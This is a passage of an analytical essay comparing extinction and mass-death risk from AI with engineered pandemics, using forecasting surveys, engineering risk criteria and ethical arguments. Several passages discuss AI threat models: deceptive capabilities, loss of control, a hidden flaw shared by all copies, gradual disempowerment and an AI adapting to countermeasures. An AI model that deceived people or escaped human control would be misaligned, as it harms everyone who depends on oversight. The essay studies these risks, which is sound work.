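In 2008, the order depended on the size of the disaster. Participants thought an engineered pandemic three times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion, but they thought AI more likely to kill everyone. Their median for AI is 5% at both of the higher levels, as if any AI disaster that killed a billion people would go on to kill the rest. For engineered pandemics, the medians imply that one in five billion-death events would end in extinction. (Medians from separate questions needn't fit together, so these ratios are only rough.)

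A 5% chance that AI kills 8 billion people gives 400 million expected deaths before 2100. The 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic gives 160 million, but there is another 8% chance of a pandemic that kills at least a billion people and leaves survivors. If such a pandemic killed 1 billion on average, the pandemic total would be 240 million, lower than AI's. At an average of 3 billion, the two totals would be equal. Smaller events would add little to either.

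Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also asked for the total number of people killed by AI but only for the deaths in the single biggest engineered pandemic, which slightly raises the AI estimates relative to the pandemic ones.

Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction and could include a future in which people survive under the control of AI systems. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. This difference in definition may explain part of the gap between Ord's 10% and the tournament experts' 3%.

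### How the tournament's two sets of figures differ

The institute collected the pathogen and AI forecasts differently. Participants discussed AI for months, but the organisers worried that written arguments about catastrophic pathogens might give someone dangerous ideas. They therefore asked about these pathogens only in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without discussion. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that only seven biorisk experts answered the second survey. The experts' 1% chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen is the median of those seven answers, while the AI figures come from about 30 AI experts.

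Williams reports that every group ranked biological risk below both AI and nuclear war. Experts in each field might also exaggerate the danger they study, but this ranking was shared by experts judging risks outside their own field. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill 10% of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.1%), according to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

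The table below converts the tournament's medians into expected deaths, as we did for the invented cases. We count an extinction as 8 billion deaths and any other catastrophe as 800 million, the minimum under the tournament's definition, and average the total over 75 years.

| | Engineered pathogen | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 95,000 deaths a year | 590,000 deaths a year |
| Experts | 1.3 million deaths a year | 4.2 million deaths a year |

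The expected harm from another COVID-19 is roughly 200,000 to 600,000 deaths a year. On the superforecasters' figures, engineered pathogens fall below that range and AI is at the top of it, while on the experts' figures both are well above it. However, more than four-fifths of the experts' figure for pathogens comes from the 1% chance of extinction, which is based on estimates from seven people. If we replace that 1% with the superforecasters' 0.01%, the experts' figure for pathogens drops to about 330,000 deaths a year, which is within the COVID-19 range.

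These totals are probably too low, because many catastrophes would kill more than the minimum. The pathogen column also leaves out engineered pandemics that kill less than 10% of humanity, and there could be many of those. An engineered pandemic that killed 100 million people would be several times worse than COVID-19 but wouldn't count.

### Does the forecasters' record favour either group?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. The specialists stayed more pessimistic, especially about AI. One way to choose between the groups is to see which has been right so far.

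The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%.

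This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk. They had said their estimate of the chance of extinction would more than quadruple, to over 1.5%, if AI reached a very advanced level by 2070. Anyone who now thinks AI is likely to reach that level should give the higher figure more weight. But there is little reason in the forecasting record to adopt the experts' figures in full. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and the institute found no correlation between a person's accuracy on short-term questions and their view of long-term risk. Correctly predicting how fast AI improves also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of whether it will kill people.

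The expert group may have started out unusually worried. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives these risks a high priority. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war. A general tendency to expect disaster would raise all of a person's estimates, so their ranking of the risks may be more reliable than their percentages.

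### The 2026 survey and its lower threshold

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher numbers. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes the full scale, which covers ten types of harm. Two of them are:

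| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

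(A loss of $50 billion fits none of the levels. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for the top level after a pilot test, because some existing harms already cost more than $10 billion a year, and this left a gap.)

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments take no new precautions. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or helping to develop weapons. The deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks was second, at 21.0%. They estimated that practical, cost-effective precautions would lower both figures to 12%, but that all 24 risks would still have at least a 5% chance.

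"Catastrophic" has a much weaker meaning here than in the tournament. COVID-19 killed seven times as many people as this threshold requires by the reported count, and 22 times as many by excess deaths. An AI disaster with a tenth of COVID-19's excess deaths would qualify, whereas the tournament's definition requires about 800 million deaths. The experts used the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a disaster that killed nobody could be catastrophic if it caused a $100 billion loss or a worldwide loss of privacy.

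This helps explain why the new figures are so far above the tournament's. In 2022, AI experts put the chance that AI would kill 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.35%, and superforecasters put it at 0.01%. We can't conclude from the 21.5% that expert fears have grown sixtyfold. The Delphi experts were also partly self-selected and rated only the risks they specialised in, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both may have pushed the estimates up.

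When "catastrophic harm" is defined this broadly, its probability is nearly useless for calculating expected deaths. The same survey answer, a 21% risk over five years, fits very different death tolls. If every such catastrophe killed exactly 1 million people, the expected toll would be 42,000 deaths a year. If one in 100 killed everyone and the rest caused only financial loss, it would be about 3.4 million a year.

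The study also gives no basis for ranking AI against engineered pathogens. It covers only AI risks, and its category for weapons and cyberattacks combines biological weapons with malware and autonomous weapons. It does give evidence that many AI specialists expect serious harm soon, including harm that a death count would leave out.

### Why an AI catastrophe is harder to estimate

The tournament's forecasters could use history as a starting point for estimating the risk of natural pandemics. Their teams most often started with a 0.3% to 0.35% annual chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years, then discussed how medicine and travel might have changed that chance. For biological weapons, most teams counted only successful attacks, so their starting rate was usually zero. Righetti instead estimated how many people could make a pathogen at home and how many would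 want to, and future arrests or failed plots could show that his estimates were wrong.

Forecasters don't agree on what an AI catastrophe forecast should predict. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of "loss of control" and found no consensus. Some definitions require that people have no clear way to regain control, while others allow for recovery. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees, based on how many people an event harms and how hard it is to stop. A *deviation* is a fairly harmless failure that people can easily contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage but can still be contained, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. If one forecaster means the second degree and another means the third, they could give very different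 probabilities even if they agree on how likely each degree is.

Small AI failures are common. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, such as car crashes and biased hiring. Extrapolating from these incidents to a catastrophe would be like extrapolating from small poisonings to a pandemic, because a biased hiring program and a system that escapes human control may have almost nothing in common except the technology.

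The number of independent chances also matters. Suppose an engineered pathogen and an AI system each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The pathogen risk comes from 1,000 independent attackers, each with about a 1 in 9,500 chance of success. The AI risk comes from 1,000 copies of one system, which has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that leads to catastrophe if even one copy is running. If the police stop half the attackers, the pathogen risk falls to about 5%. If the company shuts down half the copies, the AI risk stays at 10%, because the other 500 would share any flaw.

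Years without a catastrophe are also less reassuring in the AI case. If attackers keep trying and failing, we learn that the chance of success is low. But we learn little about the next AI system from a long safe period if the flaw appears only when systems become more capable. This contrast doesn't apply to AI misuse, because people who misuse AI are separate attackers too, and analysts can estimate their number in much the same way as for home-made pathogens.

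An AI catastrophe need not involve mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the future. According to the paper, disempowerment could happen gradually, as people hand more and more decisions to AI systems, and could coexist with material prosperity. It would become an existential catastrophe only once people had no realistic way to reverse it. The tournament's questions about deaths would miss this outcome. Pathogens have no obvious equivalent, so counting only deaths understates the harm from AI more than the harm from pathogens.

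### Counting one event twice

A pandemic that an AI system assists or starts belongs to both categories, so adding their probabilities counts it twice. The chance of at least one of the two catastrophes is:

P(AI or pathogen) = P(AI) + P(pathogen) − P(both)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chances by 2100 are:

| Type of catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI without a pathogen | 1.0% |
| Engineered pathogen without AI | 0.7% |
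| Engineered pandemic that AI assists or starts | 0.8% |

The total for AI is 1.8%, and the total for engineered pathogens is 1.5%. Adding them gives 3.3%, but the chance of either is 1.8% + 1.5% − 0.8% = 2.5%. If each shared event would kill a billion people, the simple sum adds 8 million expected deaths that don't exist. (To keep the example simple, it ignores the tiny chance that two separate catastrophes happen. In that case, both death tolls would count.)

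The overlap can also reverse the ranking, so two people could agree about every possible event and still disagree about which risk is bigger. AI leads by 1.8% to 0.7% if we count all the shared events under AI, but engineered pathogens lead by 1.5% to 1.0% if we count them under biology.

Double counting affects the combined chance of catastrophe less when one risk is much larger than the other. The chance of at least one of two catastrophes can't be lower than the larger figure or higher than the sum. With the tournament experts' 12% for AI and 3% for engineered pathogens, it must be between 12% and 15%, however much the two overlap. The range can be much wider with many categories. With 18 AI risks at exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they all described the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this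 combined chance, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. They also say that an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in two of their categories.

The tournament's pathogen and AI estimates may overlap in this way. Experts gave higher overall estimates for engineered pathogens than superforecasters did, but the two groups gave similar answers about laboratory leaks and about attacks by states and other groups. Williams suggests that the experts may have had other causes in mind, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen on purpose. If so, part of their 3% estimate for pathogens also counts as AI risk.

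A funder can avoid the question of labels by asking what each measure would prevent. In the example above, a perfect defence against pandemics would remove 1.5 percentage points of the 2.5% total. Perfect control of AI, including its misuse, would remove 1.8 points. Both benefits include the shared 0.8 points, so a funder that had already paid for one measure would gain less from the other.

### Which should rank higher?

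The more recent forecasts support people who rank AI above engineered pathogens. Ord put AI first, and in 2022 both superforecasters and experts did too, for mass death as well as extinction. There is also a plausible reason for this ranking, which is that a capable AI system might notice survivors and countermeasures and adapt to them, whereas a disease cannot plan around the limits on its spread. But AI systems may never have the abilities this would require. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone arguing that extinction could happen must explain why human intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and that evidence for one step in the argument is not evidence for the others.

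The case for ranking biology above AI is strongest for disasters short of extinction, since diseases have already killed tens of millions of people. Participants in the 2008 survey thought an engineered pandemic was more likely than AI to kill a million or a billion people. But their answers are 18 years old, and by 2022 forecasters thought AI was the more likely cause of about 800 million deaths. Those who rank biology higher can reply that AI would need some physical means of killing so many people, and that a pathogen is an obvious candidate. Defences against pandemics would then be valuable even to people who worry mainly about AI.

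Other researchers decline to give probabilities. Stix and colleagues think it highly likely that society will at some point face a threat of losing control of AI, but they don't estimate how likely any particular scenario is. Sienicki and Sienicki also decline to estimate the probability of extinction. A survey of the public connected with the tournament gives good reason for this caution. Estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect on experts and superforecasters because they are more used to probabilities or had already thought about the topic. The reader who had raised the problem replied that even a thousandfold effect would make a huge difference.

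Choosing between the risks may not require a precise probability. An AI catastrophe that kills everyone would match another COVID-19 in expected deaths if its probability were between 0.0025% and 0.0075% a year, or roughly 0.2% to 0.6% over 75 years. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is inside that range, and the experts' 3% is at least five times its upper end. If the wording of the question had inflated both estimates a thousandfold, the corrected estimates would be far below the range, and another COVID-19 would have the larger expected harm.

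## Should one disaster count for more than the same number of separate deaths?

If we judge risks by expected harm, a 1% chance of a million deaths is exactly as bad as 10,000 certain deaths. Many people reject this and give one large disaster more weight than the same number of deaths spread over many small events. This view is called *catastrophe aversion*. If they are right, the home-made pathogen of case B (a 0.01% yearly chance of a billion deaths) might deserve more concern than another COVID-19 (case A, a 2% chance of 20 million), even though its expected harm is a quarter as large.

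Probe International's *Probability Times Consequence* (1986), a conference talk, argues that the public's fear of catastrophic consequences is prudent, not irrational and emotional as engineers learn to see it. For example, homeowners knowingly pay more for fire insurance than they expect to lose in fires. That makes sense because losing a whole house hurts a family far more than 100 times as much as losing 1% of the house's value.

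The comparison is weaker for deaths, because each death happens to a different person. The millionth person to die in a pandemic loses no more than the first. Someone who thinks a large disaster is worse per death needs another reason, such as the harm to survivors when so many people die at once.

### From an average to a curve

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk with a curve rather than a single product of probability and damage. Safety engineers call this curve a frequency–number curve, or FN-curve. It plots how often accidents kill N or more people against N, usually with both axes marked in factors of ten. Kaplan and Garrick explain that the curve levels off on the left at the probability of any damage and drops on the right at the largest possible damage.

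TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, another chapter of the engineering textbook, compares two systems that both have an expected 0.01 deaths a year. One has a 1% yearly chance of killing one person, and the other has a 0.01% yearly chance of killing 100. The first system's curve starts at 1% and ends at one death, while the second's starts at 0.01% and extends to 100 deaths.

A measure proposed by a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences puts a number on that difference. It is a danger's expected deaths plus three times the standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly toll strays from its average. The standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first system. The textbook gives 0.1 for the second too, but that is right only if the 100 people live or die independently. If they all die together, as the example assumes, it is about 1.0. The measure is therefore 0.31 for the first system and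 3.01 for the second, so the rarer, larger accident counts as about ten times as bad.

### Legal limits on large accidents

Regulators have used such curves to set limits. The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed an early version in 1967, plotting the probability of reactor accidents against the amount of radioactive iodine they would release. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), Farmer thought the public was more averse to one large accident than to many small ones, so he bent his limit line to require an even lower probability for catastrophic accidents.

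Farmer's line applied to each chain of failures separately. Okrent (1975) pointed out in *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation* that the total risk could still be high if many chains lay just below the line. If a hundred different failures each have a 1 in a million chance of causing the same disaster, the total chance is about 1 in 10,000. FN-curves avoid this problem because they add up the frequencies of all accidents of a given size or larger.

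Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposes a limit of this cumulative kind for major industrial sites in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. An accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived the limit from the risks around the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements, so it rests on a political decision about one place.

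To extend the limit to other sizes of accident, one needs a rule for how quickly the permitted chance should fall as the toll rises. The usual rule is a straight line on the FN-plot:

chance of N or more deaths ≤ C ÷ Nᵅ

C sets the height of the line, and its slope is −α. With a slope of −1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely, so a single possible accident on the line has the same expected deaths whatever its size. With a slope of −2, it must be 100 times less likely. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of chemical sites and has since withdrawn, assumes a slope of −1. The Dutch line has a slope of −2.

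| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended at a slope of −1 | Dutch reference value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

An accident on the Dutch line that kills exactly 10 people causes 0.0001 expected deaths a year, while one that kills 1,000 causes 0.000001. Each death in the larger accident therefore counts 100 times as much under the Dutch line.

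The two countries use their lines differently, so the table exaggerates how much safer Dutch sites have to be. The British line is the highest risk HSE would tolerate, and operators must reduce the risk further where reasonably practicable. The Dutch line is a reference value, and Provincie Zuid-Holland's permit policy, *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), allows the provincial government to approve a site above the line if it judges the risk acceptable.

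Support for these lines has weakened in both countries. NIPV's *Impact van de omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* says that a new Dutch environment act replaces the national test of group risk with zones, drawn around hazardous sites, where fire, explosion or toxic gas could reach people. Zuid-Holland kept the calculation in its own policy, which took effect in January 2024. In Britain, HSE told its inspectors that research had questioned explicit mathematical weighting for accident size, and that expected deaths were now the preferred measure. Yet HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says that decisions on safety spending should still consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

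HSE warns that its limit applies directly only to major industrial installations, and a rough calculation shows that the British and Dutch lines fit pandemics badly. If a laboratory accident could start a pandemic that killed 20 million people, the extended British line would allow a chance of 1 in 2 billion a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate for one laboratory, 0.01% a year, is 200,000 times that limit, while Fouchier's estimate of 1 in 33 billion is below it. Even Fouchier's estimate is about 12 million times the Dutch limit. No laboratory could show that it met such a limit, because the chance of an error in its safety analysis would be far greater than the permitted risk.

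### Why limit lines give inconsistent answers

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that these lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions, because a site passes or fails at the single point where its curve comes closest to the line or exceeds it by the most, regardless of the rest of the curve.

Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, a set of engineering slides, shows how much this can matter. Take a line with a slope of −1 that allows a 1% yearly chance of at least one death, the same as the extended British limit. A site with only one possible accident, exactly on the line, causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. Another site's curve might touch the line at every number from 1 to 1,000. Its expected deaths are the chances of reaching each successive death, added together:

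0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075

Both sites are just acceptable, although one kills 7.5 times as many people on average.

A limit on how often accidents may kill N or more people can give inconsistent results when two systems are combined. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example in which the limit is 1/N accidents a year. One system has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people, and another has 0.01 accidents a year that each kill 100. Each system is exactly at the limit, and therefore just tolerable, so the two together should be just tolerable under a doubled limit of 2/N. But together they have 0.11 accidents a year that kill at least 10 people, which is only 55% of the 0.2 that the doubled limit allows.

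An operator could exploit the gap by counting the two systems as one, which would let it raise both accident rates by about 80% and still pass. A regulator could prevent this by applying the original 1/N limit to the pair, but it would then reject a combination of two systems it had approved separately. Whether the systems pass therefore depends on where someone draws the boundary of a site, which doesn't change how many people die.

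Evans and Verlander recommend minimising the average harm from accidents instead. Their criticism rules out one kind of limit but leaves open whether large accidents deserve extra weight. One way to give them extra weight is to multiply each possible accident's probability by the square of its deaths, then add up the results. Two sites then have the same total whether they are counted together or separately.

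Høj also objects to the weights themselves. A slope of −2 corresponds to squaring the number of deaths. If preventing one isolated death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, squaring makes an accident with 1,000 deaths as bad as a loss of 7 trillion francs. He puts the world's yearly income at under 100 trillion. At case A's 20 million deaths, the same rule gives a loss equal to about 28 million years of world income. Squaring may have merits for chemical plants, but nobody could act on that valuation of a pandemic.

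He recommends estimating and counting the indirect consequences of a large accident. For case B, adding 350 million deaths from the failure of hospitals, power and food supplies would raise the expected harm from 100,000 to 135,000 deaths a year. Matching case A would take 3 billion indirect deaths. Direct estimates like these are very uncertain, but they rest on assumptions people can debate, such as whether the power would fail, while an exponent of 2 includes no such assumptions to check.

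### How fairness can favour the larger gamble

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a wish to share risks fairly can count against catastrophe aversion. Suppose a danger threatens two people. Under the first policy, one is certain to die and the other is safe. Under the second, each has an independent 50% chance of dying, so there is a 25% chance that both die. Both policies give one expected death, and many people would prefer the second because it shares the risk equally.

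But the first policy always kills exactly one person. The second has a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one and a 25% chance of killing both. Anyone who judges policies only by the number of deaths and still prefers the second must think that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one, whereas catastrophe aversion requires them to be more than twice as bad.

Treating fairness as a separate consideration from the number of deaths avoids the conflict. This seems logically right to me, but a regulator then has to decide how many deaths a gain in fairness would justify. It also has an odd consequence for the worst disasters, because an AI catastrophe that killed everyone (case C) would spread its harm perfectly equally, and hardly anyone would count that in its favour.

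### The three cases under different rules

Each of these attitudes corresponds to a rule for ranking the invented cases. Case C has a 0.01% yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people.

| Rule | Case A | Case B | Case C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 400,000 | 100,000 | 800,000 | C, A, B |
| Probability × deaths squared | 8 trillion | 100 trillion | 6,400 trillion | C, B, A |
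| Expected deaths + 3 standard deviations | 8.8 million | 30 million | 241 million | C, B, A |
| Probability × square root of deaths | 89 | 3 | 9 | A, C, B |
| Worst case only | 20 million | 1 billion | 8 billion | C, B, A |
| Expected deaths, ignoring chances below 0.1% a year | 400,000 | ignored | ignored | only A remains |

Every rule that counts both severity and probability ranks case C above case B, because the two are equally likely and C kills more people. The disagreement is about where to rank case A, the ordinary pandemic.

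The home-made pathogen (case B) overtakes case A at an exponent well below 2. Case B kills 50 times as many people as case A but is 200 times less likely, so the two rank equally when 50 raised to the exponent equals 200, which happens at about 1.35. Above that, case B ranks higher. Below about 0.88, case A overtakes the AI catastrophe. The order by expected deaths therefore holds only for exponents between about 0.88 and 1.35.

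Giving larger disasters extra weight barely changes the assessment of home-made pathogens if their likely death tolls are small, so it can't replace evidence that a billion-death epidemic is possible. On the log-normal curve that Righetti uses, home-made epidemics cause about a fiftieth of case A's expected deaths. If each toll is squared to give larger epidemics more weight, the ratio is still about a fiftieth, because the epidemics on his curve are mostly smaller than COVID-19 and only the rare large ones gain from the squaring.

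Of the last two rules in the table, ranking by the worst case ignores probability, so it would put case C first even if its chance were one in a trillion. The other rule, ignoring small chances, takes no account of how severe an unlikely case would be. Its answer also depends on the period considered, because cases B and C are below the threshold in any one year but well above it over 75 years.

### Precaution when nobody knows the probability

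The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a rule for decisions when the probability of harm is unknown. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he rejects the strong precautionary principle, which requires governments to act against any possible serious harm without waiting for proof, because he argues that it forbids everything. Banning a new drug may prevent side effects, but it also lets people die of the disease, so the principle rules out both banning the drug and allowing it.

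He keeps a limited version for catastrophes whose probability nobody can reliably estimate. In those cases, he thinks governments may reasonably concentrate on preventing the worst outcome, but should still consider what the precautions cost and what risks they create, and choose the cheapest effective ones.

Sunstein's limited principle runs into the original problem when either choice could lead to catastrophe. Tight restrictions on virus research might prevent an accidental pandemic, but they might also delay a vaccine that would have stopped a natural one. To choose, a government has to judge which is more likely, and the principle was meant for cases where it can't. Applying the principle also requires at least a rough probability, to tell a plausible catastrophe from a far-fetched one. The principle therefore works best for cheap precautions that add no serious danger, such as a stockpile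 of respirators.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that heavy-tailed losses can overwhelm an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. The tail is heavy partly because we have few observations from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and allowing for error in that estimate makes extreme outcomes more probable.

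Weitzman's argument also relies on extra income being worth more to people who have less. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a small chance of a disaster that cuts the world's income to a tenth, and that each further tenfold cut is ten times less likely. Suppose also that each tenfold cut makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. Each step then adds ten times as much as the one before to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future. The sum grows without limit, so a society that followed the calculation would give up almost everything today to protect itself. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

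William Nordhaus, another economist, objected in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the harm grows without limit as income approaches zero. The second condition implies that society should pay nearly any price to remove even a minute chance of total ruin, but people don't behave that way towards asteroids or any other remote danger.

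If the possible harm has a limit, the expected harm is no longer infinite. Weitzman accepted this but argued that the answer then depends heavily on where one sets the limit. For deaths among people now alive, the limit is 8 billion. Case C reaches that limit, and its expected harm is still finite, at 800,000 deaths a year. Weitzman's argument is a good reason to study the worst outcomes closely, but concluding that they outweigh everything else also requires a view about how much worse than 8 billion deaths an outcome could be.

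### Is the extra weight a value or an error?

People might give large disasters extra weight because they care about something a death count omits, or because fear distorts their judgement. Psychologists have looked for evidence of both.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic describes a study in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Forty members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first, as did 30 students. Fifteen professional risk assessors put it 20th. The professionals' rankings closely followed yearly deaths, but the other two groups' rankings did not.

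In the original study, the League members and students estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of all 30 hazards in an average year, typically under 30, but they expected roughly 100 times as many in a disastrous year. Slovic found that perceived risk rises with "dread", a cluster of features that includes catastrophic potential, lack of control and an unfair distribution of harm. Because these features tend to occur together, we can't tell from the rankings how much of the fear comes from the size of a disaster.

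In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995), Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes separated the effect of an accident's size from the effect of its setting. They asked people to compare deaths on the London Underground with deaths on the roads. People valued safety on the Underground about 50% more highly because of the setting, and there was no significant premium for preventing many deaths in one accident. This is direct evidence against the idea that the public wants regulators to give deaths more weight when they occur in larger accidents, although the study concerns accidents with tens of deaths and its findings may not apply to a catastrophe that kills a billion people.

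Other experiments show that strong feelings make people neglect probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), asked students what they would pay to avoid a hypothetical loss:

| Loss to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The chance rose 99-fold in both rows. Payments to avoid losing the money rose 18-fold, while payments to avoid the shock less than doubled.

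Sunstein found a milder version of the effect with cancer. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, raised the average payment by far less than tenfold. It rose from about $70 to about $190 when he described the cancer plainly, and from about $130 to about $240 when he described it in gruesome terms.

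Neglect of probability would lead people to overrate cases B and C, because their low probability is the main reason to worry less about them. But people are also insensitive to large numbers, which would lead them to underrate these cases. William Desvousges and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

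In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and about 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. People seemed to respond to the share of victims saved, so each life saved counted for less when the death toll was higher.

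Someone with this second bias may feel that a billion deaths are hardly worse than 20 million, and so underrate the home-made pathogen. So we can't dismiss concern about case B as a product of bias, or assume that correcting people's biases would reduce it. A better test is to show people the chances and death tolls side by side, in several equivalent forms, and see whether they still want to give the larger disaster extra weight.

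### How people compare near-extinction with extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, tested the most extreme comparison in studies with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. The researchers described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead.

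In one of the main studies, only about 23% of participants judged the difference between 80% of people dying and everyone dying to be greater than the difference between nobody dying and 80% dying. By a simple death count the majority is right, since the first 80% of deaths are four times as many as the last 20%. Weighting a disaster by the square of its deaths gives the same answer. The exponent would have to exceed about 3.1 before the last 20% of deaths outweighed the first 80%. People who think extinction is uniquely bad must therefore have a reason other than ordinary catastrophe aversion.

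The other versions of the question suggest what it is:

| Version of the question | Share who thought the last step was the greater difference |
|---|---|
| People die | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% |
| Catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 40% |
| Survivors would go on to build a very good future | 77% |

In the zebra and sterilisation versions, less human death and suffering draws people's attention, and more of them notice that the last step also ends the species. The reminder has a similar effect without changing the events, which suggests that some people in the first group had overlooked the long-term consequences. The last version adds a fact about what extinction would prevent. Someone who changes their answer on learning that fact hasn't made an error either time. They are giving weight to people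 who don't yet exist, which none of the rules in the ranking table does.

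## Should a small chance of human extinction outweigh more likely harms?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber's question about extinction is a variant of one that the philosopher Derek Parfit asked in 1984. Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of the world's people with one that kills everyone. He held that the second would be many times worse, although it kills only about 1% more people, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by Ord's critic David Thorstad, opens with Parfit's question.

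Other philosophers have built on this to argue that preventing extinction should take priority:

1. Extinction would prevent every future life as well as ending every present one.
2. If humanity survives, a vast number of people could still be born.
3. Their lives would be worth living, and losing them is as bad as losing the same number of life-years now.
4. A loss that is a million times as large deserves the same weight at a millionth of the probability.
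5. People today can make extinction at least slightly less likely.

If all of this is right, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction can be worth more than preventing smaller, more likely harms. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If Earth supports a billion people for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ people (10 million billion) could each live for a century. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would be worth 100 million lives.

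The argument applies directly to case C, the AI catastrophe that kills everyone. Case B, the home-made pathogen that kills a billion people, would leave 7 billion survivors who could have descendants. Future generations would lose far less than in case C, unless the pandemic led to a permanent collapse.

### Three estimates of extinction from disease

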